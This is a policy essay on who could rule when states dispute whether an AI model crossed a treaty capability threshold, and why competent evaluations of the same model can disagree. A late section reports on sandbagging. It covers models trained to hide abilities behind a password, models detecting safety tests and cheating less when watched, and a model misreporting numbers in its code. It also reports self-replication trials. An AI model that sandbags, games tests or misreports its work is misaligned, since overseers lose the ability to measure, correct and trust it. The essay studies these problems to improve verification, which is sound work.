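# Who decides when states disagree about what an AI model can do

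## What such a dispute is about, and who could rule on it today

Governments, companies and independent laboratories test what AI models can do, and some people now want to base international rules on the results. A state would promise that no model under its control exceeds a certain level of ability, or that any model that does stays unreleased until safeguards are ready. One government could then say that another's model has exceeded the level, the other could deny it, and both might have test results to support their claims. Similar disputes have arisen in arms control for decades, at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). No treaty yet sets such a limit for AI, and no one has the job of ruling on disputes about it.

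### Testing a model and drawing a line

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Evaluators give the model a set of tasks of one kind, such as breaking into practice computer networks, along with software tools and a limited amount of time and computing power, and count how many tasks it completes. The score depends on the test setup (the tools, limits and scoring rules) as well as on the model. For example, the same model may complete more tasks if given more time.

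A capability threshold is the level of tested ability or behaviour at which an agreement's duties or bans begin. AI developers already set thresholds for themselves. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal to governments launched at the United Nations in September 2025, cite OpenAI's rule that if a model exceeds a critical level of cyber-offence ability, the company must halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI writes that threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its own model has crossed it. If a state judged its own model this way, no other state would be satisfied.

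The same organisers list limits that states might adopt, without endorsing any of them. One would ban "AI systems capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". To test for replication, evaluators could put a model on a sealed network with a spare computer and watch whether it copies itself across. If they ask it to and it succeeds, they have shown that it can. If they give it unrelated work and it copies itself anyway, they have shown that it does so unasked, which is much more alarming. "Capable of" fits the first test and "without explicit human authorization" fits the second, so two states could sign the same sentence and mean different things by it.

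Specialists have not settled the vocabulary either. In February 2026 Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution held the fourteenth round of their unofficial US-China talks on AI and security. According to CISS (2026), the participants were still clarifying terms related to "loss of control".

### An invented case

The treaty, states and figures in this example are fictional. The treaty forbids releasing a model without agreed safeguards if it can complete more than half of the tasks in an agreed pool of expert-level cyber tasks. A model comes out in one country, the accused state, without those safeguards. A second country, the accusing state, draws 200 tasks from the pool and reports that the model completed 116 of them, or 58%. The accused state's national institute has separately drawn 200 tasks from the same pool and reports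 that the model completed 92, or 46%.

It is tempting to ask which institute got it wrong. Possibly neither did. They ran different tasks, and the treaty's limit concerns the whole pool, which neither of them ran. Before anyone can say who is right, though, it helps to notice that the two governments are arguing about four things at once:

1. What did the model do under test?
2. Does that result meet the treaty's definition of crossing the threshold?
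3. Did the accused state breach its duty?
4. What should happen now?

What the model did is mostly a technical matter. Specialists can read the logs, check that 116 runs ended in success, look for a broken tool or a scoring mistake, and run the tasks again. The accused state may refuse them access, which is a political act, but once they have the logs, their nationality should not change how many successes they count.

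The definition is harder to settle. States may disagree about whether a model that succeeds on its third attempt at a task has "completed" it. They may also disagree about whether "the model" means the version on sale, which may refuse many requests to attack a computer, or the same model with those refusals removed. Specialists can work out what score each reading would give, but not which reading the states agreed to. If the text doesn't define these terms, somebody has to choose a reading after the fact, when everyone knows which side each one favours.

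A crossed threshold also doesn't prove that the state did wrong. The treaty in the example bans release without safeguards, so a ruling on breach has to cover who released the model and whether any of the agreed safeguards were working. If a private company released it, the ruling also has to settle whether the state is responsible for the company's act or only for supervising the company with reasonable care. The accused state has a respectable excuse, because its own institute had placed the model below the threshold. Whether honest reliance on a national test counts as a defence is a legal question, but the answer depends partly on whether the test was technically sound.

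The last question, how other states should respond, is political and can't be settled by a test score. They could demand that the model be taken off the market, accept new safeguards, suspend some of the accused state's rights under the treaty, or drop the matter. A recall may be pointless if outsiders already have copies.

States choosing a judge need not have one body answer all four questions. At the IAEA and the OPCW, permanent expert staff inspect and report, and a subset of member states votes. The overlap between the questions also matters to this choice, because a government that fears the consequences has a strong reason to dispute the measurement, where its objections will sound scientific. The accusing state needs a finding, meaning a formal decision that a fact or a breach has been established, and it needs that finding to bind the accused state even when the accused state objects.

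### Who could make that finding in December 2026

Nobody could. The bodies that exist do have some of the parts, and it is worth seeing which.

National institutes have most of the testing skill. The main one in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It evaluates models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under voluntary agreements, but it does not license models and cannot block a release. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people who know how to test a frontier model have no power over it, while the agencies with that power don't know how to test it. The gap exists in China too, where many ministries have a stake in AI and none is clearly in charge of judging the risks of advanced models. The invented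 case assumes better conditions, since the accused state has an institute with a definite result that its government stands behind.

Recent American policy does not make an international role easier. A June 2026 executive order created a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers may give the government up to 30 days of access before release, and that the order expressly disclaims any licensing regime. A foreign government can hardly accept a ruling based on a threshold it is not allowed to read, though secrecy is justified because a published cyber benchmark could reveal offensive and defensive methods. Asia Society notes that officials reportedly told CAISI in June to pause publication of its evaluation reports, and that the center's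 ties to sometimes politicised US assessments of Chinese models make it an awkward diplomatic counterpart.

Ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union but not China, launched an international network of the institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 it took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare methods and run joint testing exercises. This is useful because a test setup that many institutes had already tried would remove some of the excuses in the invented case. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describes the network as well placed to help verify an agreement. But no treaty currently entitles it to demand a model from an unwilling state, and an accused state outside the network would have little reason to accept its findings.

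The United Nations has two new bodies, and neither hears complaints. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and a three-year remit to assess evidence. Its co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations in its first report, on the grounds that recommendations would politicise its work. A panel that avoids general policy advice is unlikely to rule against a named country. It could perhaps publish a useful brief on how to interpret two conflicting evaluations.

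The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the UN's forum for governments. All 193 member states could take part in its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside companies, academics and civil society. The sessions consist of plenaries on broad themes such as safe and trustworthy AI. According to Tanner and colleagues, its current mandate covers only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027. If the invented dispute broke out today, the accusing state would have to wait five months before it could make a speech about it there.

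In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China is promoting. Chinese officials present it as a platform for deepening cooperation on innovation, which is different from judging a member's models.

### The American and Chinese channel

A dispute about a leading model would quite likely involve the United States or China, so their direct talks matter more than most of the above. During Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, as China's foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Their teams discussed AI again during trade consultations in September. At Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the leaders established a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

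Each government published its own wording, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents side by side. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, with the next exchange due "by" November. The Chinese text calls it an "AI Dialogue" and puts the exchange "in" November. The two texts describe the dialogue's purpose in almost the same words, as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Such an exchange produces no findings, and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wanted to be sure of that. In a statement quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, he wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

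The incident channel is narrower still, meant to let either government warn the other quickly about a serious event. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of mid-November, neither side had publicly explained who would staff it, what counts as an incident or what should follow an alert. A test score of 116 out of 200 may not qualify as an incident. If it did, the accusing state could report that score, and the accused state could reply with its own figure of 92.

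One item on the American agenda comes close to addressing such disputes. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. Shared testing practices would reduce the technical part of any later dispute. China's public summary of the plans did not mention such an exchange.

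It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, and Xi called for coordination against AI security risks (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Back in Washington, Bessent said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither account mentions a session of the dialogue. Officials may have held one quietly around the summit, or they may not have met that month. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

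The channel also may not last. An earlier US-China dialogue on AI opened in Geneva in May 2024 but did not continue after the change of American administration. Asia Society says this was mainly because generalist diplomats ran it without support from technical institutions.

### The call for an agreement by the end of 2026

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree on limits for AI by the end of 2026, and to have the agreement operational and robustly enforced by then. More than 300 prominent figures signed it, including Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, and they had hoped for much more progress by now. The organisers' own plan was slower than this demand. It included an AI summit in India in February and the Geneva dialogue in July, and ended the year with either a UN General Assembly resolution or a ministerial statement, either of which would only have started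 negotiations.

Since the launch, the organisers have held six workshops in five countries and engaged diplomats from more than twenty. They report that the same six areas of risk came up every time, including offensive cyber ability. This is some evidence of agreement on what to worry about, but weaker evidence of agreement on limits, because most people who attend a workshop on red lines want red lines. With less than four weeks of the year left, there is no sign of the agreement itself. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI.

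The organisers propose that an impartial technical body modelled on the IAEA check compliance, with standard auditing methods and the independence to test any country's systems. In the hypothetical case, this body would produce a third score. The organisers do not specify who would decide if the accused state rejected that score too.

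## Why two competent tests of the same model can disagree

In the invented case, an impartial body seeking a third score would first have to decide which version of the model to test, what software to put around it and how long to let it run. Any of these decisions could change the score by more than the 12 points between the two national institutes' scores. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools, further training, more time or repeated attempts. Competent institutes do different amounts of it, so they can report different scores for the same model.

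### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In November 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the foundation's other figure, 70.3%, for the top version, GPT-6.2 Astra. The lower score comes from the foundation's standard test setup, while the perfect score needed a special setup, as *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also points out.

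ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives fuller figures for the previous model. The foundation's standard setup gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the record of a game when it grows long. The foundation ran both setups at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

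| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, adapted setup | Rounded cost, standard setup | Rounded cost, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

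At low effort, the model's scores under the standard and adapted setups differ by 80 points. Extra spending doesn't explain the gap, because the adapted setup cost less in every row. If a treaty's threshold were 50%, a tester using only the standard setup could still put this model above or below it by changing the effort setting.

OpenAI had already objected to the standard setup in July. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, and its staff reviewed the games to find out why. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to keep working out each game from scratch. On the public games, changing both settings raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize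 replied, according to The Decoder, that a standard approach without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. Since September, ARC Prize has promised to report both scores, with labels.

ARC Prize has a good argument if the aim is to rank companies. For a treaty that limits dangerous ability, the higher score matters more, because someone who means to misuse a model will not pick software that makes the model forget. Labelling each score with its setup also helps only if people read the labels. ARC Prize's summary table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in the same column, though GPT-5.6 was tested on the standard setup and GPT-6 on the adapted one. On the standard setup, GPT-6 scored 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for basing its launch claims on the higher score.

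OpenAI found the fault in the software because a low score embarrassed the company. Under a treaty, a developer whose government was accused of letting a model cross a threshold would have a strong incentive not to investigate the software, because a low score would support its government's defense.

### The British cyber test

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test much closer to what a cyber treaty would need. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models started on a computer with access to the network but no login. They had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password in the research department, which would give them control of its Windows systems. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest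 cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the test conditions AISI disclosed. The network ran automated protection software, but no security staff watched it or responded to the intrusion. A Windows feature that guards stored passwords was off because it worked badly with the simulation. The machines lacked recent security patches. A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. But AISI noted that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the results.

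According to Constantin, AISI said that the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. Part of that threshold concerns "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". The developer and the government institute agreed, so they did not have to argue over the wording. In a treaty case, the accused state would first dispute the word "hardened". It could fairly ask whether a network with a faulty router and a missing protection counts as hardened. Twenty-three successes in 23 completed runs do not settle that question, because every run used the same network.

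AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so it warns in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not reflect performance in public use, where the safeguards are on. An accused state will usually want the safeguards on, because a refusal counts as a failed task, while the accusing state will want them off, on the grounds that users may find ways around them. In the invented case, the accusing state has the better argument. The treaty makes safeguards a condition of releasing a capable model, so it would be odd to let a safeguard lower the score used to decide whether the model needs one.

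A shorter time limit would also have changed the results. Zorz gives the median successful run as 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. If a second institute had stopped every run after 24 hours, at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes would have become failures, while at least six of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 would still have succeeded. The accused state gains from a short limit and can defend it as realistic or affordable. The accusing state can reply that a few hundred dollars is very little for an attacker to spend.

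### Attempts, versions and scoring rules

A model that succeeds in 20% of independent attempts at a task will succeed at least once in ten attempts with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. In the invented case, suppose the model always solves 80 of the accused state's 200 tasks, never solves another 60, and has a 20% chance of solving each of the other 60 on any attempt. With one attempt at each task, it will complete 92 on average, or 46%, which is the accused state's figure and below the threshold. With three attempts it will complete about 109, or 55%. With ten it will complete about 134, or 67%, which is well above the threshold.

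The accusing state will want to count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, since an attacker can keep trying. The accused state will want to allow only one attempt, and can argue that nine failures on a real network would probably alert the defenders. AISI has acknowledged that its earlier simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so failures there used up only time and money.

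Testers can also get different scores from the same results if they define success differently. One of those earlier simulations, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A tester who counts finished attacks gets 30%, while one who counts steps gets 69%. If the threshold were 50%, the model would exceed it only when steps are counted, so the accused state would insist on counting finished attacks and the accusing state would insist on counting steps.

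Two tests may also use different versions of a model under the same name. Anthropic later supplied a newer checkpoint, a copy saved later in the model's development, which was also called Claude Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that this checkpoint finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. In the Zero Energy test, AISI used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, a few days before OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced the public one. An accused state will prefer whichever version scores lowest, and may say that the accusing state tested a version nobody can buy.

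The mix of tasks can shift a score just as far. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, reports success rates of 63% on the easy challenges in one set, 30% on the medium, 39% on the hard and 0% on the elite. By choosing the proportions, a government could get any average from 0% to 63%. The invented treaty's agreed pool at least prevents that, if both institutes draw from it at random.

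### Training, language, leaks and graders

A tester who holds a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can train it further to remove refusals or improve a skill. The accused state will object that the result is a new model that its accuser made. The objection is strong if the tester trained the model on tasks from the treaty's own pool. It is weaker if the tester only removed refusals from a model with public weights, because outsiders will do the same, and a test that omits this step will understate what the versions in circulation can do.

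Refusals can also depend on the language of the test. CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Hacking ability may not vary with language in the same way. Still, an accused state benefits if testers use only the language in which its model refuses most, and the accusing state benefits if they try several languages and keep the highest score.

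Some mistakes push scores up. A model that saw the answers during training may repeat them without being able to solve anything similar. For this reason, the foundation reports leading scores only on tasks it has held back, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A leak helps the accusing state by raising the model's score, so the accused state has a reason to allege one whenever it loses. If both governments hold the agreed pool of tasks, the accused state's developer could also train a model to fail them.

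Finally, two tests can disagree because their graders judge the same work differently. The Zero Energy test left graders little to decide, since the password either matched or didn't, but other tasks leave more room. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test of whether models cheat when a task offers an easy shortcut. The graders marked some runs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as cheating. At first peralice took this for a bug, because the model's account of its work sounded honest, but a closer reading showed that the model had misreported numbers in its code and the graders were right. A human or AI grader who trusts a model's summary will pass more of its work, which helps the accusing state, while one who rejects every success that exploited a flaw in the test helps the accused state.

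The international network of AI institutes has run joint exercises to expose such differences. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and the participants concluded that even small differences in method could affect the results. A later exercise compared models in ten languages and found that AI graders still needed human checks. No government stood to lose anything from the scores, so the exercises could reveal honest differences in method but not how institutes behave when the result matters to their own side.

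### American tests of Chinese models

The closest thing to a real dispute between states is CAISI's published series of evaluations of Chinese models. In the first, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI tested a newer model in April 2026, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put it about eight months behind the frontier.

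In July, CAISI and AISI jointly examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 within a week of its release. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 performed significantly below the most recent leading models on cyber tasks. A joint result carries more weight than an American one alone, although China would not regard Britain as neutral. The result was also preliminary, and a week is not long to learn how to get the best performance from an unfamiliar model.

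All these results make the United States look good, but that does not make them wrong. They come from a commercial rivalry, where an American official is pleased to see a Chinese model score badly. Under a treaty with a capability threshold, the same official might be pleased to see it score well, because a high score would support an accusation. Even if CAISI used identical methods, its choices about time, attempts and tools would draw much more suspicion under the treaty.

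Some American politicians already stress the danger of Chinese models more than their lag. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the risks are growing as Chinese models become more capable, and that the models' behaviour and security properties can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Both claims may well be true, but a state could use the second to dismiss any low score for a Chinese model, whoever ran the test.

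One Chinese response in September was aimed at a think tank rather than at CAISI. The Center for a New American Security in Washington had estimated that Chinese AI was 3 to 12 months behind, and had urged the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of any major model release. A Chinese journal, *Wenhua Zongheng*, translated the report. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) republished the translation with the journal's warning that the text contains obvious American projection and does not represent objective fact. The journal questions the authors' motives but does not dispute their measurements. A scientific reply would have to rerun the tests and identify which choices had changed the scores.

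In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that an American model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, had copied itself onto a computer in half of its trials, and that a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, had done so in 90%. The team contrasted these results with reports from OpenAI and Google that rated the self-replication risk of their own leading models as low. The companies and the university had tested different models with different supporting software, so both could have been right. The team reported the higher figure for the Chinese model, which gives little sign of a national motive.

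In all these cases the weights were public or soon would be, or the developer sold access, so no state had to ask another for a model. No state alleged that a legal limit had been crossed.

### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

A model may also sandbag, meaning that it scores below its real ability on a test, either through its own conduct or because its developer arranged it. In 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that developers can do this by training models to hide particular abilities from testers unless the prompt contained a password. A model trained this way could get a low score from an honest institute, and the institute's logs would show only wrong answers.

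A model that holds back on its own must first recognise that it is probably being tested. This recognition, which researchers call evaluation awareness, has become common. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that in Chinese models it rose from near zero to close to American levels within a few months. The underlying research, by Neo Research, covered Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). While working through one scenario, the DeepSeek model wrote that the scenario was likely fictional.

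A model can recognise a test without changing what it does. In an experiment, peralice added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the slightly older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covered a single test environment, but the difference between two successive versions suggests that testers can't assume the next model will behave like the last.

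In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six behaved less safely in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. This may be why peralice's line worked, since it told the model that its behaviour was under examination. On 3 December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) set out the limits of fixed tests and described the monitoring and adversarial audits that the company runs alongside them.

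These experiments measured conduct, so they bear most directly on a limit such as "no copying itself without authorisation". They do not show a model deliberately failing a hacking task it could have completed. For a threshold based on ability, the relevant evidence is that models can detect a test and adjust to it, and that developers can train them to hide a skill. This makes a low score doubtful, but it doesn't prove that any particular low score is false.

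A high score is stronger evidence than a low one. A model that breaks into a network under proper supervision has shown that it can, and sandbagging could not have produced the success. The accused state can still allege a leaked answer, outside help, a lenient grader or an unrealistic network, but experts can look for each of those in the logs and the test setup. A failed task has more possible explanations, and several of them leave no trace. The model may lack the ability, may have needed another attempt, or may have held back, or the test software may have discarded its reasoning.

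In the invented case, the accusing state's 116 successes, once experts have checked them, show that the model can do those 116 tasks. The accused state's 108 failures show only that the model did not complete those tasks under the conditions that state's institute used. This does not settle the case in the accusing state's favor, because how well 200 tasks represent the whole pool is a statistical question. But for its 46% to count, the accused state will have to show how hard its institute tried to get a higher number.

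## Setting a threshold and a standard of proof that can settle a case

The drafters of the invented treaty could have ruled out most of the two institutes' excuses in advance. They agreed on a pool of tasks and a limit of one half, but not on the number of attempts, the time allowed or the version of the model. States can settle such details fairly easily while no model is near the limit, but once one is, each government can work out which choices would help it.

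### What the clause has to fix

Some wording gives a tester nothing to measure. In March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, proposed five limits in its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. One is that no AI system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". Two institutes could agree on everything a model did and still disagree about "unduly". The limit on cyberattacks would also be hard to test, though it looks firmer. It covers attacks "resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm", and an attack on a practice network causes no losses, so testers would have to guess what a real victim would have lost. The scientists did call for methods of testing their limits before any model came close to them.

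The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* calls for limits that are well-defined and measurable. It acknowledges that a ban on advising people about weapons of mass destruction is hard to define, because effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. For example, an answer that is useless to a teenager might give a trained chemist the information they were missing.

For the invented treaty, a clause that two institutes could apply in the same way might read:

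> A model crosses the threshold if it can complete more than 50% of the tasks in the agreed pool. The technical secretariat keeps the pool secret and draws the test tasks at random. Testers use the software in the annex and allow four attempts at each task, with at most 48 hours and $500 for each attempt. A task is complete if, on any attempt, the model retrieves the file hidden in the target system. "Model" means the publicly released version, with its refusals removed.

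The technical secretariat, the treaty body's permanent expert staff, holds the pool so that neither government can leak it or train a model on it. The other numbers are partly arbitrary, since some attackers would spend more than $500 and others would give up after two attempts. But it is far better for both states to accept debatable numbers beforehand than to argue about ideal ones during a case.

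The annex will become outdated, though, because better software will appear and a test with old tools will understate what a model can do for an attacker. Somebody therefore needs the power to update the test, and people disagree about how often. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares proposals for limits on the computing power used to train a model. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want states to meet at least once a year to review the limit, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising it as often as every couple of months. Diplomats can't easily negotiate that often, so the secretariat would have to make the frequent changes.

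The secretariat could replace leaked tasks and update the software, but only the states could change the 50% limit. Even then, a batch of easier tasks would in effect lower the limit without a vote. The secretariat could guard against this by running several older models on the old and new tasks and accepting the replacements only if the scores match.

A change to the threshold should not affect a complaint that a state has already lodged. Companies don't have to follow such a rule. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons alongside assessments of its models. Anthropic may have had good reasons for both updates, but a state that changed a threshold during a dispute would not convince other states.

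### The argument over perplexity

States could avoid tasks, tools and graders if a single computed number, such as perplexity, tracked ability well enough. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Eight days later the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be or who would check.

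A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. If it always gives the piece that comes next a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. A better predictor has a lower perplexity, and a perfect one would have a perplexity of 1. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that OpenAI's measure is the logarithm of perplexity, which is essentially pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored roughly 0.99 on this measure and that OpenAI's latest models have dropped below 0.8.

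A treaty clause such as "no model with a loss below 0.75 on this text" would be attractive because two institutes testing the same model on the same text should get the same number, whatever their governments hoped for. They would not have to agree on a time limit, a number of attempts or a grader. However, they would need the raw model from the end of pretraining, which is not the version that customers use.

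Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but listed three drawbacks. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) gives his figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Loss also doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback on its results.

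Kaplan also expects a limit on loss to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks makes models more likely to depart from their developers' intentions. A company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes how a developer could cheat a perplexity limit by building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Because the model gives Z a probability of zero, its perplexity on any text containing a Z is infinite. An auditor would spot that trick at once. But a company might also change how it splits text into pieces, or train the model to predict several pieces at a time, and it may be unclear whether that is cheating or ordinary engineering. Auditors would have to read the training code and data,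 and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Enforcing a limit that seemed to require no judgment would then require an intrusive inspection and a ruling on the company's intent.

One common complaint about the proposal is easier to fix. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of the curves. Larsen and his co-authors think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of texts.

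Gains in ability that don't show up in loss are a bigger problem for a treaty. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among reasoning models with public weights, ability at a fixed perplexity rises about half as fast as ability at the frontier. He is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models. If it does, states would have to keep tightening a limit on loss to keep dangerous ability from rising.

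Loss would work better as a trigger for further testing than as the definition of a breach. Many draft agreements already use training compute, the number of calculations that go into training a model, as an "initial filter" for deciding which models need scrutiny. Loss could be used the same way, with every model below a certain loss required to take the cyber test. Larsen and his co-authors support a perplexity limit as one measure among several. Kaplan would also track ability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but testers would again have to argue about tools, attempts and effort.

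### What 200 tasks can show

Suppose the states keep the task pool. The accusing state's score of 58% comes from 116 successes on 200 tasks, and another 200 tasks from the same pool would give a somewhat different score. The standard error, the typical size of this variation, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. Here it is 3.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 51% to 65%. For the accused state's score of 46%, or 92 successes out of 200, the interval is about 39% to 53%.

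Although the intervals overlap, the two tests probably don't agree within their margins of error. The gap of 12 points is 2.4 times its standard error of about 5. If both institutes were measuring the same thing, chance would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time. Experts should therefore compare the test setups. A difference in the number of attempts allowed could alone explain nearly all of the gap. In the mix of tasks supposed earlier, where the model has a 20% chance per attempt at each of 60 tasks, allowing four attempts instead of one raises the expected number of successes from 92 to about 115.

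Combining the two results would also be a mistake. Together the institutes recorded 208 successes on 400 tasks, or 52%, but if one allowed four attempts and the other allowed one, 52% isn't the model's success rate under either condition.

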